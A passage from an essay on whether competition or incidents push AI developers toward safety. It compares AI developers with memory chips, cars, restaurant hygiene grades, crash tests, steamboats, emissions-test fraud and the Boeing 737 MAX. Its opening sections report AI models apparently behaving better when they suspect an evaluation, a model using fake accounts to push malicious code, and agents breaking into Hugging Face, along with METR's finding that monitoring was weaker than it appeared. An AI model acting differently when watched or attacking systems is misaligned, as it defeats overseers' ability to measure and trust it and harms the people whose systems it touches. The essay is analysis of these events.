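Some of the fall might also come from models recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected an evaluation. If Mythos 5 never recognised the sandbox as a test, and Mythos 5.2 behaves just as badly whenever it thinks a situation is real, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 92% of the tests to bring the rate down to 3.1%. That is conceivable, because in a separate test by the institute, an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96% of the time.

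The result for Opus 5.5 is some evidence that the improvement is real. Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, even though Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. If suspicion explained most of the fall in the rate, Opus 5.5, which voiced it less often, should have behaved noticeably worse. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

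### A six-week delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its files from theft. Amodei wrote that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

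The July break-in at Hugging Face may have changed what Anthropic thought it should prepare for, even if nothing went wrong in November. Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) identifies the break-in as the motivating case. Amodei warned then that a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

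Employees also applied pressure earlier. In July, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research done by AI. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay cost. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), though one morning's trading in a volatile share is weak evidence. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve,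 which puts sales at risk more directly.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that postponing one training run by six weeks would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's research continues in the meantime.

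Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects this shorter wait to matter more if Anthropic applies it to every model while AI is taking over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to driving near a cliff in fog at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90.

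These estimates are evidence against the idea that one company's caution can slow the whole race very much. But if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, a benefit the estimates don't measure, the delay could reduce risk even though dangerous capabilities arrive only days later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that rivals will follow a developer that takes costly precautions, and the clearest mechanism he gives is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for precautions that customers never see, because researchers understand them and developers compete hard for researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea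 but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to fit in.

Within a day of Amodei's September proposal for a slower pace, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed it, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. But a developer can endorse a slower pace without giving anything up, so a rival postponing its own training for the same reasons would be much better evidence of a race to the top.

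### Whether small incidents already work as triggers

The incidents of 2026 prompted costly changes that customers had not demanded. OpenAI paused training and redesigned its tests, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records. The companies made these changes without a disaster, but it usually took a victim outside the company or a journalist to get them to act, since OpenAI's internal warnings in May and early July had achieved too little.

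These incidents fall short of triggering accidents, though, because most of the response has been voluntary. Australia was still planning its rules. The White House has backed an accord that recommends that developers give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have, which Anthropic had already promised on its own. Insurers began to exclude AI risks before these incidents. A small incident therefore seems able to change the behavior of the developer that caused it, and sometimes of a rival that fears the same fault, but developers that have had no such scare can carry on as before.

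It is also unclear whether the changes have made developers safe enough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

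Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access when it separately assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have passed the point Anthropic had chosen as an early warning.

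METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be a good reason, but it means competition also keeps buyers, insurers and lawmakers from seeing some of the best evidence about a developer's risks.

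## Industries where quality improved without a disaster

In 1980, one of the largest customers of American memory-chip makers announced the results of its own measurements of their products. The chipmakers could not remove evidence before outsiders saw it, whereas Anthropic could do so with METR's assessment. Carmakers, restaurants and crash-test engineers later faced similar comparisons. Producers responded in each case without a disaster, although the evidence that customers benefited varies a lot.

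### Memory chips

On 25 March 1980, Richard Anderson, a manager at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), told a seminar in Washington that memory chips from three Japanese suppliers had failed far less often than chips from three American ones. HP had tested more than 300,000 chips, according to HP Memory Project, a website of former employees' recollections.

Later accounts disagree about how much better Japanese chips were than American ones. HP Memory Project says the Japanese chips did up to five times better in HP's inspections on arrival and were up to ten times more reliable in use. The Los Angeles Times' *In the Chips* says their defect rate was 1/27 of the American rate. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1983) printed the figures themselves in *Manufacturing*.

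| Supplier | Failed inspection on arrival | Failed in use, per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese 1 | 0% | 0.010% |
| Japanese 2 | 0% | 0.019% |
| Japanese 3 | 0% | 0.012% |
| American 1 | 0.19% | 0.090% |
| American 2 | 0.11% | 0.059% |
| American 3 | 0.19% | 0.267% |

On average, the American chips failed in use about ten times as often as the Japanese ones. The figure of 27 probably comes from dividing the worst American rate by the best Japanese one. The fivefold difference in failures on arrival can't come from this table, since none of the Japanese chips failed that inspection.

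Such small percentages matter to a company that puts many chips in each machine. At the average rates, a computer with 100 chips running day and night would have a memory failure about every ten months with American chips and about every eight years with Japanese ones. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reprinted a trade newspaper's estimate that a faulty part cost $5 to find and replace on a circuit board, $50 in a finished system and $500 once a customer had it. At $500 each, failures would cost about $550 more per machine each year with American chips than with Japanese ones.

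HP was much better placed than the travel company with its chatbot because it bought enough chips to measure rare failures, could trace each failure to a supplier, and bore much of the cost itself.

American manufacturers suspected that Japanese firms were sending their best chips to important customers such as HP. OTA thought this implausible as a general practice, because those firms would have had to send worse chips to everyone else, including buyers at home. But its own survey of buyers found a smaller gap. For chips of the same size (16K, or about 16,000 bits), the American failure rate in use was 0.125% per 1,000 hours, less than five times the Japanese rate of 0.027%. One American supplier's chips did better than those of two of the three Japanese suppliers. Among older 4K chips, the American ones failed inspection half as often as the Japanese ones, although the survey covered only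 one Japanese supplier of 4K chips.

American suppliers then improved quickly. HP also measured how many chips failed after a *burn-in*, a period of running them hot to expose the weak ones early. The average failure rate for American suppliers fell from 0.97% in the first half of 1980 to 0.35% in the second half, while the Japanese average barely changed, from 0.25% to 0.24%. One American supplier reduced its rate from 1.2% to 0.2%.

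OTA attributed part of this improvement to the competitive pressure that the publicity created. By 1983, it was citing reports that several American firms' 16K chips were about as good on average as Japanese ones. It wasn't sure that American firms had caught up more generally, because the Japanese were still improving and nobody can measure a chip's reliability until it has been used for years.

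### How Intel caught up

A manufacturer can deliver fewer bad chips by testing more and throwing more away, but making fewer bad chips in the first place is harder. The usual measure is *yield*, the percentage of finished chips that work. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, published these average yields in *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992).

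| | 1981 | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American manufacturers | 55% | 60% | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Japanese manufacturers | 45% | 75% | 79% | 85% | 93% |

In the years after HP's announcement, American manufacturers delivered better chips, but their yields hardly rose. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) describes the same pattern at Intel. Its co-founder Robert Noyce visited customers in Japan in 1978 and learned that Japanese suppliers delivered chips with far fewer defects. Intel hired more test engineers, bought better testing machines and gave production workers more freedom to report problems early. Between 1980 and 1984, defects in its delivered chips fell by almost 90%, and some customers stopped inspecting them. Yields doubled, but only to about 50%, and the factories' machines still ran only a fifth of the time.

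The larger change followed a price war. Starting in autumn 1984, Japanese firms cut the price of EPROMs by 90% in nine months. These memory chips, which keep their contents when the power is off, had been Intel's most profitable product. Intel lost about $200 million in 1986, and its managers wondered whether the company would survive.

Craig Barrett, Intel's new head of manufacturing, closed eight factories and dismissed nearly 5,000 workers. He took factory managers to Japan, and Intel's engineers spent long periods at two Japanese companies that made chips for it. Intel's engineers used to remove a source of dirt only after proving that it reduced yields, but now they copied the Japanese practice of cleaning everything. Intel also paid equipment suppliers a bonus if their machines kept running, and built new factories as exact copies of the plant where it had developed the process, down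 to the length of the pipe connections. By 1992, yields were above 80%, and machines were running about 60% of the time.

No accident harmed Intel's customers, but the company came close to disaster. Rivals' lower prices forced it to make changes it hadn't made despite several years of complaints about quality. So price competition doesn't always reduce quality. In chip-making, the improvements that prevented defects also reduced costs, because each wafer of silicon produced more chips that Intel could sell. Six weeks of extra safety tests on an AI model don't recover their cost in this way.

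The quality of chips on the market also rose because weak producers left. The Los Angeles Times reports that seven of the nine American makers of DRAMs, the main type of computer memory, had stopped making them by 1986. Intel was one of the seven and concentrated on microprocessors instead. A history that covers only the surviving producers can therefore understate how harsh competition was, although buyers could still get good chips from Japan.

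Governments helped the survivors. In 1986, under American pressure, Japan agreed to minimum prices for its chips and to open its market further. The American government also paid about half the costs of Sematech, a research group that the industry had founded in 1987 to improve manufacturing. GAO quotes a research firm that credits Sematech with helping to reduce the Japanese lead in yields from 15 percentage points in 1986 to 9 in 1991. George Scalise of National Semiconductor told the Los Angeles Times that most of the well-known American companies would have gone out of business without the legal cases against Japanese pricing. Competitors gave Intel a reason to improve and a model to copy, but it also had time to improve because governments protected it from competition.

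### American cars after Japanese entry

Most people own only one or two cars at a time, so they learn about the reliability of others from friends, mechanics and magazines, which may disagree. OTA found such disagreement about television sets. *Consumer Reports* surveyed more than 40,000 owners of one size of Zenith television and rated the brand worse than average for reliability, while a survey of 60 repair shops ranked Zenith first. Much of the burden of an unreliable car also falls on its owner, who pays for repairs after the warranty ends and spends days without a car.

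Japanese manufacturers had about a fifth of the American car market by 1980. Many buyers first chose small Japanese cars because fuel was expensive, then found that the cars needed fewer repairs. American carmakers closed many factories. Lécuyer notes that they also sent teams to study Japanese production and set up joint ventures with Japanese companies.

One of these ventures came close to an experiment, because the factory's management changed but most of its workers did not. General Motors (GM) closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982 and reopened it with Toyota in 1984, with Toyota managing the plant. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that in 1987 the Fremont factory had about 45 assembly defects per 100 cars, the same as a Toyota plant in Japan, while a traditional GM plant in Massachusetts had about 130. American workers could build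 cars as well as Japanese workers did if the factory was organised in the same way.

GM was slow to apply what it had learned to its other factories. In 1989, American companies' plants in North America still averaged about 82 assembly defects per 100 cars, compared with 60 for plants in Japan, according to Womack and colleagues. American brands as a group first did slightly better than foreign ones in J.D. Power's survey of new-car owners in 2010, with 108 problems per 100 cars against 109. That survey counts every problem owners report in the first 90 days, including confusing controls, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. It is also a poor guide to how a car will hold up after ten years.

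Imports probably explain much of the improvement. Better electronics and machine tools don't easily explain why American companies caught up with Japanese ones, because they would have made everyone's cars more reliable. But Japanese companies had fewer faults left to fix, so the gap might have narrowed somewhat anyway. Competition was also weaker than it could have been, because Japan limited its car exports to the United States from 1981 under American pressure. Without a comparable car market that had no Japanese imports, nobody can say how much of the improvement the imports caused.

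Reputation was slow to change too. The Fremont plant built almost identical cars for both companies, but buyers paid more for the one with a Toyota badge. OTA likewise expected Japanese television brands to keep their image of reliability for years, even if American ones had become just as good. A company that has lost its customers' trust can therefore improve its product and still wait a long time to be paid for it, which makes the investment less attractive, especially to managers who need results soon.

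### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Diners have even less information than car buyers. They rarely see the kitchen, and someone who falls ill two days later may not know which meal caused it. In the magazine Choices, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that before the county began grading Los Angeles restaurants, only a quarter would have earned an A. Inspectors then couldn't punish a restaurant for violations if it scored above 60 out of 100.

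Reputation did help a little. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to be clean, and that restaurants were cleaner in areas with more regular customers. Hygiene tended to be worse in tourist areas, as Klein and Leffler's argument predicts, since tourists are unlikely to come back whether or not they get food poisoning. Franchised restaurants, which independent owners run under a chain's name, tended to take advantage of the chain's reputation, because an owner who skimps on cleaning keeps all the savings but shares the damage to the name with every other restaurant in the chain.

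In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county responded within weeks, requiring restaurants to display a letter grade near the entrance from January 1998. The scandal changed the rules much as an accident might have, which shows that reform can happen without a disaster. But the case doesn't show that competition alone would have produced the grades, because restaurants had always been free to post their inspection scores.

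Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after hygiene grades appeared, and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Jin and Leslie argued that restaurants must have improved, because diners moving to cleaner restaurants didn't explain the whole decline.

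According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), food-related hospital admissions fell by 13% in Los Angeles in a year and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Los Angeles therefore had about 16% fewer admissions than if it had followed the rest of the state (87 instead of 103.2 for every 100 the year before). Jin and Leslie estimated a 20% reduction in a fuller analysis. In its own study, the county health department also attributed part of a 13.1% decline to the restaurant hygiene grades, according to California Healthline's *Hospitalizations From Food-Borne Illnesses Decline in Los Angeles County*.

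For years, restaurant hygiene grading was a leading example of how public information can improve quality. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more hospital data, better methods and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and found no support for the 20% reduction. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness there was unusually high and would probably have fallen anyway.

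Suppose a county usually has 350 admissions a year and an outbreak raises the number to 420. When the outbreak ends, admissions fall 17%, back to 350, even though kitchens are no cleaner. Comparing the county with the rest of the state doesn't solve the problem if the outbreak was concentrated in one region. The numbers in Los Angeles were small enough for this to matter. According to the county study, there were 382 admissions in 1997, and 13% of that is only about 50 people.

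Ho and colleagues cast doubt on the health benefits but not on the rise in inspection scores. The higher scores, however, are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than they appear. Once grades affect sales, a restaurant owner with 89 points has a strong reason to argue with the inspector for one more, which would raise the grade from B to A. Some of the increase may therefore reflect more generous inspectors. Restaurants may also have fixed problems that lost them points, such as a missing thermometer, without doing much about the causes of serious illness.

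### A new crash test

Carmakers have competed openly on crash-test results since the 1990s. Ford had advertised safety as early as 1956, but buyers then had no independent test for comparing its cars with others. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, now runs several such tests. Insurers pay many of the costs when people are hurt in crashes, so they have a financial reason to find weaknesses that buyers can't see.

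In August 2012, IIHS introduced its *small-overlap* test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front on the driver's side, as it might hit a tree or a pole. The main beams that absorb the energy of a crash can miss the obstacle, and the impact can then push the front wheel towards the driver's feet. IIHS had found that such crashes accounted for nearly a quarter of the serious injuries and deaths among front-seat occupants in frontal crashes. American law didn't require cars to pass such a test.

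The first 11 cars tested were all luxury or near-luxury models. Only three received one of the top two ratings, "good" or "acceptable", while four, from Audi, Lexus and Mercedes-Benz, were rated "poor". Most of these expensive cars lacked protection that customers couldn't see. Ordinary cars had the same weakness, and in May 2013 only two of 13 small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) passed.

Manufacturers then redesigned their cars quickly. Toyota modified the existing Camry, and its rating rose from "poor" in December 2012 to "acceptable" about a year later. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those earned a "good" rating afterwards. Manufacturers had reason to hurry because, from 2013, a car needed one of the top two ratings in this test to win the institute's highest award, which they like to use in advertisements.

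In 2016, IIHS took seven small SUVs with "good" ratings for the driver's side and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a "good" rating there. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. When IIHS began to rate the passenger's side as well in 2017, ten of the first 13 midsize cars were rated "good". In the 1990s, English hospitals had similarly favoured what buyers could see.

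The evidence on deaths is encouraging but modest. IIHS's researchers estimate that drivers of cars rated "good" in the small-overlap test are about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". For its older frontal test, in which more of the car's front hits the barrier, the figure is 46%. The smaller figure makes sense because the small-overlap test covers only some frontal crashes, and by 2012 nearly all cars already did well in the older test. People who choose highly rated cars may also drive more carefully, which would make the ratings look more useful than they are. But engineers can measure how far a crash pushes the dashboard and pedals towards the driver, so it's fairly certain that the redesigned cars protect people better in small-overlap crashes.

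### What the improvements had in common

Ordinary buyers needed help to discover most of these faults. HP could find them itself because it bought chips in huge numbers. Car buyers relied largely on surveys of other owners, and diners relied on county inspectors. Buyers couldn't judge how well a car would protect them in a crash until the insurers' institute drove cars into a barrier. Competition improved quality once someone had given buyers a way to compare it. The travel company would need similar help to learn which model deletes fewer records.

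To improve quality, a measurement also had to affect the producer's income. HP could buy its chips from Japan, diners could avoid a restaurant with a C for hygiene, and a poor crash rating could put off people about to spend $30,000 on a car. Publishing results would have achieved less if every product had been equally bad. American chipmakers and carmakers had accepted their own defect rates for years, until rivals showed that much lower rates were possible.

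The examples of chips and car defect surveys concern reliability. Restaurant grades and crash tests concern safety, but mainly the safety of customers and the people who eat or travel with them. For example, a stiffer car frame protects the driver but not pedestrians. These improvements therefore don't help much in predicting whether AI developers will protect people other than their customers from scam messages.

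The insurers' institute is the closest model for that problem, because its funders pay for injuries to people outside the insured car as well as inside it. They profit from finding a danger before it causes claims, even if no buyer has asked about it. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies lacks this incentive to fund tests.

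## Industries where competition left safety low or made it worse

In autumn 1955, Ford tried to sell its new models on safety. It changed course within months, and many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". Carmakers began to compete openly on crash-test results only four decades later. Competition among steamboat owners, among garages that test exhaust emissions, and between Boeing and Airbus also left people exposed to harm, though for different reasons.

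### Ford's 1956 campaign

Researchers at Cornell University estimated that a fifth of the people hurt in car crashes were hurt because the crash threw them out of the car. Being thrown out more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, though many drivers thought it would save them. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US transport department, describes how Ford compared 81 cars with seat belts to 81 similar cars without them in similar accidents. Belts reduced injuries by about 60%.

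For a few months, carmakers competed on safety in a small way. Ford gave all its 1956 cars stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the impact in a crash. It sold seat belts and a padded dashboard as extras, and set aside a third of an enlarged advertising budget to promote safety. General Motors (GM) had said it wouldn't offer belts, but by late autumn it was offering them too.

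Chevrolet, GM's main brand, then pulled ahead in sales. In January 1956 Ford's management told its publicists to play safety down, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. According to The Henry Ford museum's notes on *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, the industry concluded that safety didn't sell.

The sales figures don't support the conclusion that talk of crashes drove customers away. Ford's share of new cars rose slightly, from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ford sold fewer cars than the year before because the whole industry did. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet, and adds that Ford kept the safety features until at least 1959.

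Customers bought the extras, too. About 45% ordered the padding. Ford said one buyer in seven ordered belts, though Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2%. Both figures are high for a new option. Only 4% of Ford's customers had ordered power steering in its first year, and 6% had ordered tinted glass. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, so a shortage may have held down belt sales.

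Still, more than 85% of Ford's buyers bought cars without seat belts, and a rise of 0.8 percentage points in market share is too small to show that the advertising paid for itself. Safety appealed to a minority of buyers, which might have been enough to keep a safety feature on sale but not to make every carmaker fit it.

Buyers also had trouble telling a good seat belt from a bad one. Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, and 26 failed, including belts that GM offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Common standards would have helped, but the carmakers' association, which GM dominated, opposed an early attempt to write them.

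GM's leaders feared that mentioning danger would make driving seem less fun. With half the market, GM would bear about half of any fall in demand for cars, while Ford would get much of the benefit from advertising safety. Ralph Nader and other critics later claimed that GM executives had pressed Ford to end its safety campaign. Chevrolet's lead in sales could explain Ford's decision even without pressure from GM, but GM's part in blocking standards suggests that the industry suffered partly from too little competition.

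### How the law of 1966 came about

Nearly 50,000 Americans died on the roads in 1965, a few at a time, and no single crash changed the law. Carmakers paid little for these deaths, and GM said preventing accidents was the job of driving teachers, the police and road builders.

In November 1965 Nader, then a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting dangers they knew how to reduce. A Senate subcommittee had already begun hearings on car safety. Early in 1966, reporters revealed that GM had hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, and in March GM's president apologised to the senators on national television. Both houses of Congress then unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set safety standards for every new car. President Johnson signed it in September.

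The spying injured nobody, but the scandal, like a triggering accident, gave Congress a reason to act on a danger that researchers had documented more than ten years earlier.

Deaths per mile driven fell faster after the law than just before it. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reprints National Safety Council figures that imply a fall of 8% between 1957 and 1967 and 39% over the next ten years. A lower national speed limit, introduced in 1974, also contributed to the second fall. But the rate had dropped by 43% between the mid-1940s and 1957, even though there were no federal standards for new cars.

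Ronan argues that Ford's retreat delayed the adoption of seat belts by ten years and that 200,000 people died as a result. That figure is almost certainly too high, because it relies on Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 people a year, which is plausible only if nearly everyone wore them. As late as 1983, only about 14% of Americans did. At that rate, Ford's estimate implies roughly 28,000 deaths over the ten years. Installing belts protects few people if most don't wear them, and neither Ford's advertising nor the 1966 law made people wear them.

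### Steamboats

Steamboat passengers were even less able to judge safety than car buyers, because even the people running the boats often didn't know why boilers exploded. Some believed that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded.

Low water was a common cause of steamboat boiler explosions. Before about 1850, the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at the dock anyway, because raising steam again took valuable time. The water level fell, the fire weakened the exposed metal, and the boiler could burst while passengers were still getting on and off. This fits the claim that rivals give up safety for speed. Races between boats are the most famous explanation for the explosions, but Langlois and colleagues consider it debatable whether racing caused many of them.

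Passengers and crews died, and owners lost their boats. Some states tried to make owners pay more. Kentucky, for example, banned races and held owners liable for injuries caused by neglecting its safety rules, according to the Kentucky Historical Society. But Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls the state inspection laws virtually ineffective, because each applied only to travel within one state.

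The U.S. Congress moved slowly even after disasters. An explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, but a bill to investigate high-pressure boilers died in the House. In 1830, an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The government responded by paying the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, and the researchers blew some up and disproved the hydrogen theory. A bill to require inspections failed in 1832. In April 1838, an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati, and that summer Congress passed the first federal safety regulation.

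The 1838 steamboat law required inspections, but Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, describes its rules as loosely worded. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, and accidents continued. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before Congress passed a new law in August 1852. That law denied a licence to any passenger steamer that failed to comply. It also reformed the engineering workforce, introduced new safety devices and created a federal inspection service, according to Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*.

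Langlois and colleagues compared the explosions with the distance people travelled on the Mississippi and the other western rivers. The figures below are averages of their yearly rates per 100 million person-miles, counting both passengers and crew.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 5.4 | 39 | None |
| 1831–38 | 2.0 | 21 | None until July 1838 |
| 1839–45 | 1.0 | 8 | Weak |
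| 1846–52 | 0.8 | 10 | Weak |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 3 | Strong |

Steamboat travel became much safer before any federal law could have had an effect. Owners had reason to protect their expensive boats, and craftsmen kept making small improvements to the machinery. Langlois and colleagues conclude that the 1838 law had no dramatic effect on the steady improvement in safety. They suggest that the government's research may have helped more than its regulation.

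The figures give less support for steady improvement in the 1840s. The risk of death per mile didn't fall between 1839–45 and 1846–52, and because many more people were travelling, the average number killed each year rose from 64 to about 158. Newspaper readers would have noticed more deaths without knowing that travel was far safer per mile than in the 1820s.

Explosions on the western rivers fell abruptly after 1852, from 16 that year, which killed about 240 people, to five in 1853, which killed ten. (The count of more than 700 deaths covers the whole country.) Better pumps and gauges were already spreading, but they are unlikely to have caused such a sudden drop by themselves. In a letter to Scientific American, published as *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter of the law boasted that not a single passenger had been lost on the Mississippi or its tributaries in its first seven months.

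Deaths per mile rose in 1858–60 to about twice the average for the law's first five years, though they were still less than half the 1846–52 level. Steamboats offer some support to both sides of the argument about accidents. Owners and mechanics made most of the improvement per mile without an effective law, but a further large improvement came only after a series of disasters prompted Congress to pass one. Earlier disasters had led to failed bills, a useful study and a law that did little.

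### Garages that test exhaust emissions

Steamboat passengers wanted safe boilers, but a driver who takes an old car for an emissions test usually wants it to pass, however much it pollutes. Failing can mean paying hundreds of dollars for repairs, while the pollution mostly harms other people.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 licensed garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages couldn't undercut each other because the state fixed the price of a test, but they could attract customers by being lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a loyal customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

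Mechanics could cheat even though the test read data from the car's own computer. For example, they could erase the stored fault codes and test the car before its computer detected the fault again. The researchers had no direct record of cheating, so they looked for garages that passed more cars than expected given the cars' characteristics.

The researchers measured competition by counting the other garages within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the general area. Each additional nearby garage raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Because only about 7% of cars failed, that means roughly one failing car in 80 would pass instead.

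| Cars or garages | Rise in pass rate for each extra nearby garage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | 0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established garages | 0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | 0.29 |

No such increase appeared at garages that had no customers to lose because they tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies. This makes it less likely that the overall pattern comes from other features of crowded areas, such as mechanics learning tricks from their many neighbours.

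More competition among garages was associated with more passes only for older cars, which is further evidence of cheating because the rules made it easier to pass those cars by erasing their fault codes. After a mechanic erases the codes, the car's computer has to repeat several self-checks. A car from 2000 or earlier could take the test with two self-checks unfinished, but a newer car with only one. Age could account for part of the difference, since older cars also fail more often and their owners had more to gain from a lenient garage.

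New garages responded most strongly to competition, perhaps because they had few regular customers and couldn't offer an introductory price. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was about one percentage point lower than that of established garages. The estimates imply that new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals.

Competition also explains only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. A garage in New York had 1.6 nearby rivals on average, and that much competition was enough to turn about 2% of failures into passes. A garage with no nearby rivals still has a reason to cheat, because it wants its customers to come back. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and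 manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Nobody can trace one child's asthma to one garage, so this kind of failure is unlikely to produce a triggering accident. The state inspected the garages, and in 2010 it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. For newer cars, the rule that allowed only one unfinished self-check seems to have done more, because it made it harder for garages to give customers what they wanted.

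AI developers could put outside evaluators under the same pressure. If a developer chooses and pays the auditor of its models, an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the contract to a more lenient one. Having more auditors would then make audits less reliable, unless someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines know far more about aircraft than drivers know about cars, and regulators must approve every design before it carries passengers. Flying had also become extremely safe when two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

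The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the design back to December 2010. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, had just launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told employees that Boeing would probably build a completely new small aircraft by the end of the decade. He saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the old 737.

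That spring, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years. Boeing changed its plans, and by the end of August it had launched a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of the planes. One analyst put the cost of developing the re-engined 737 at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

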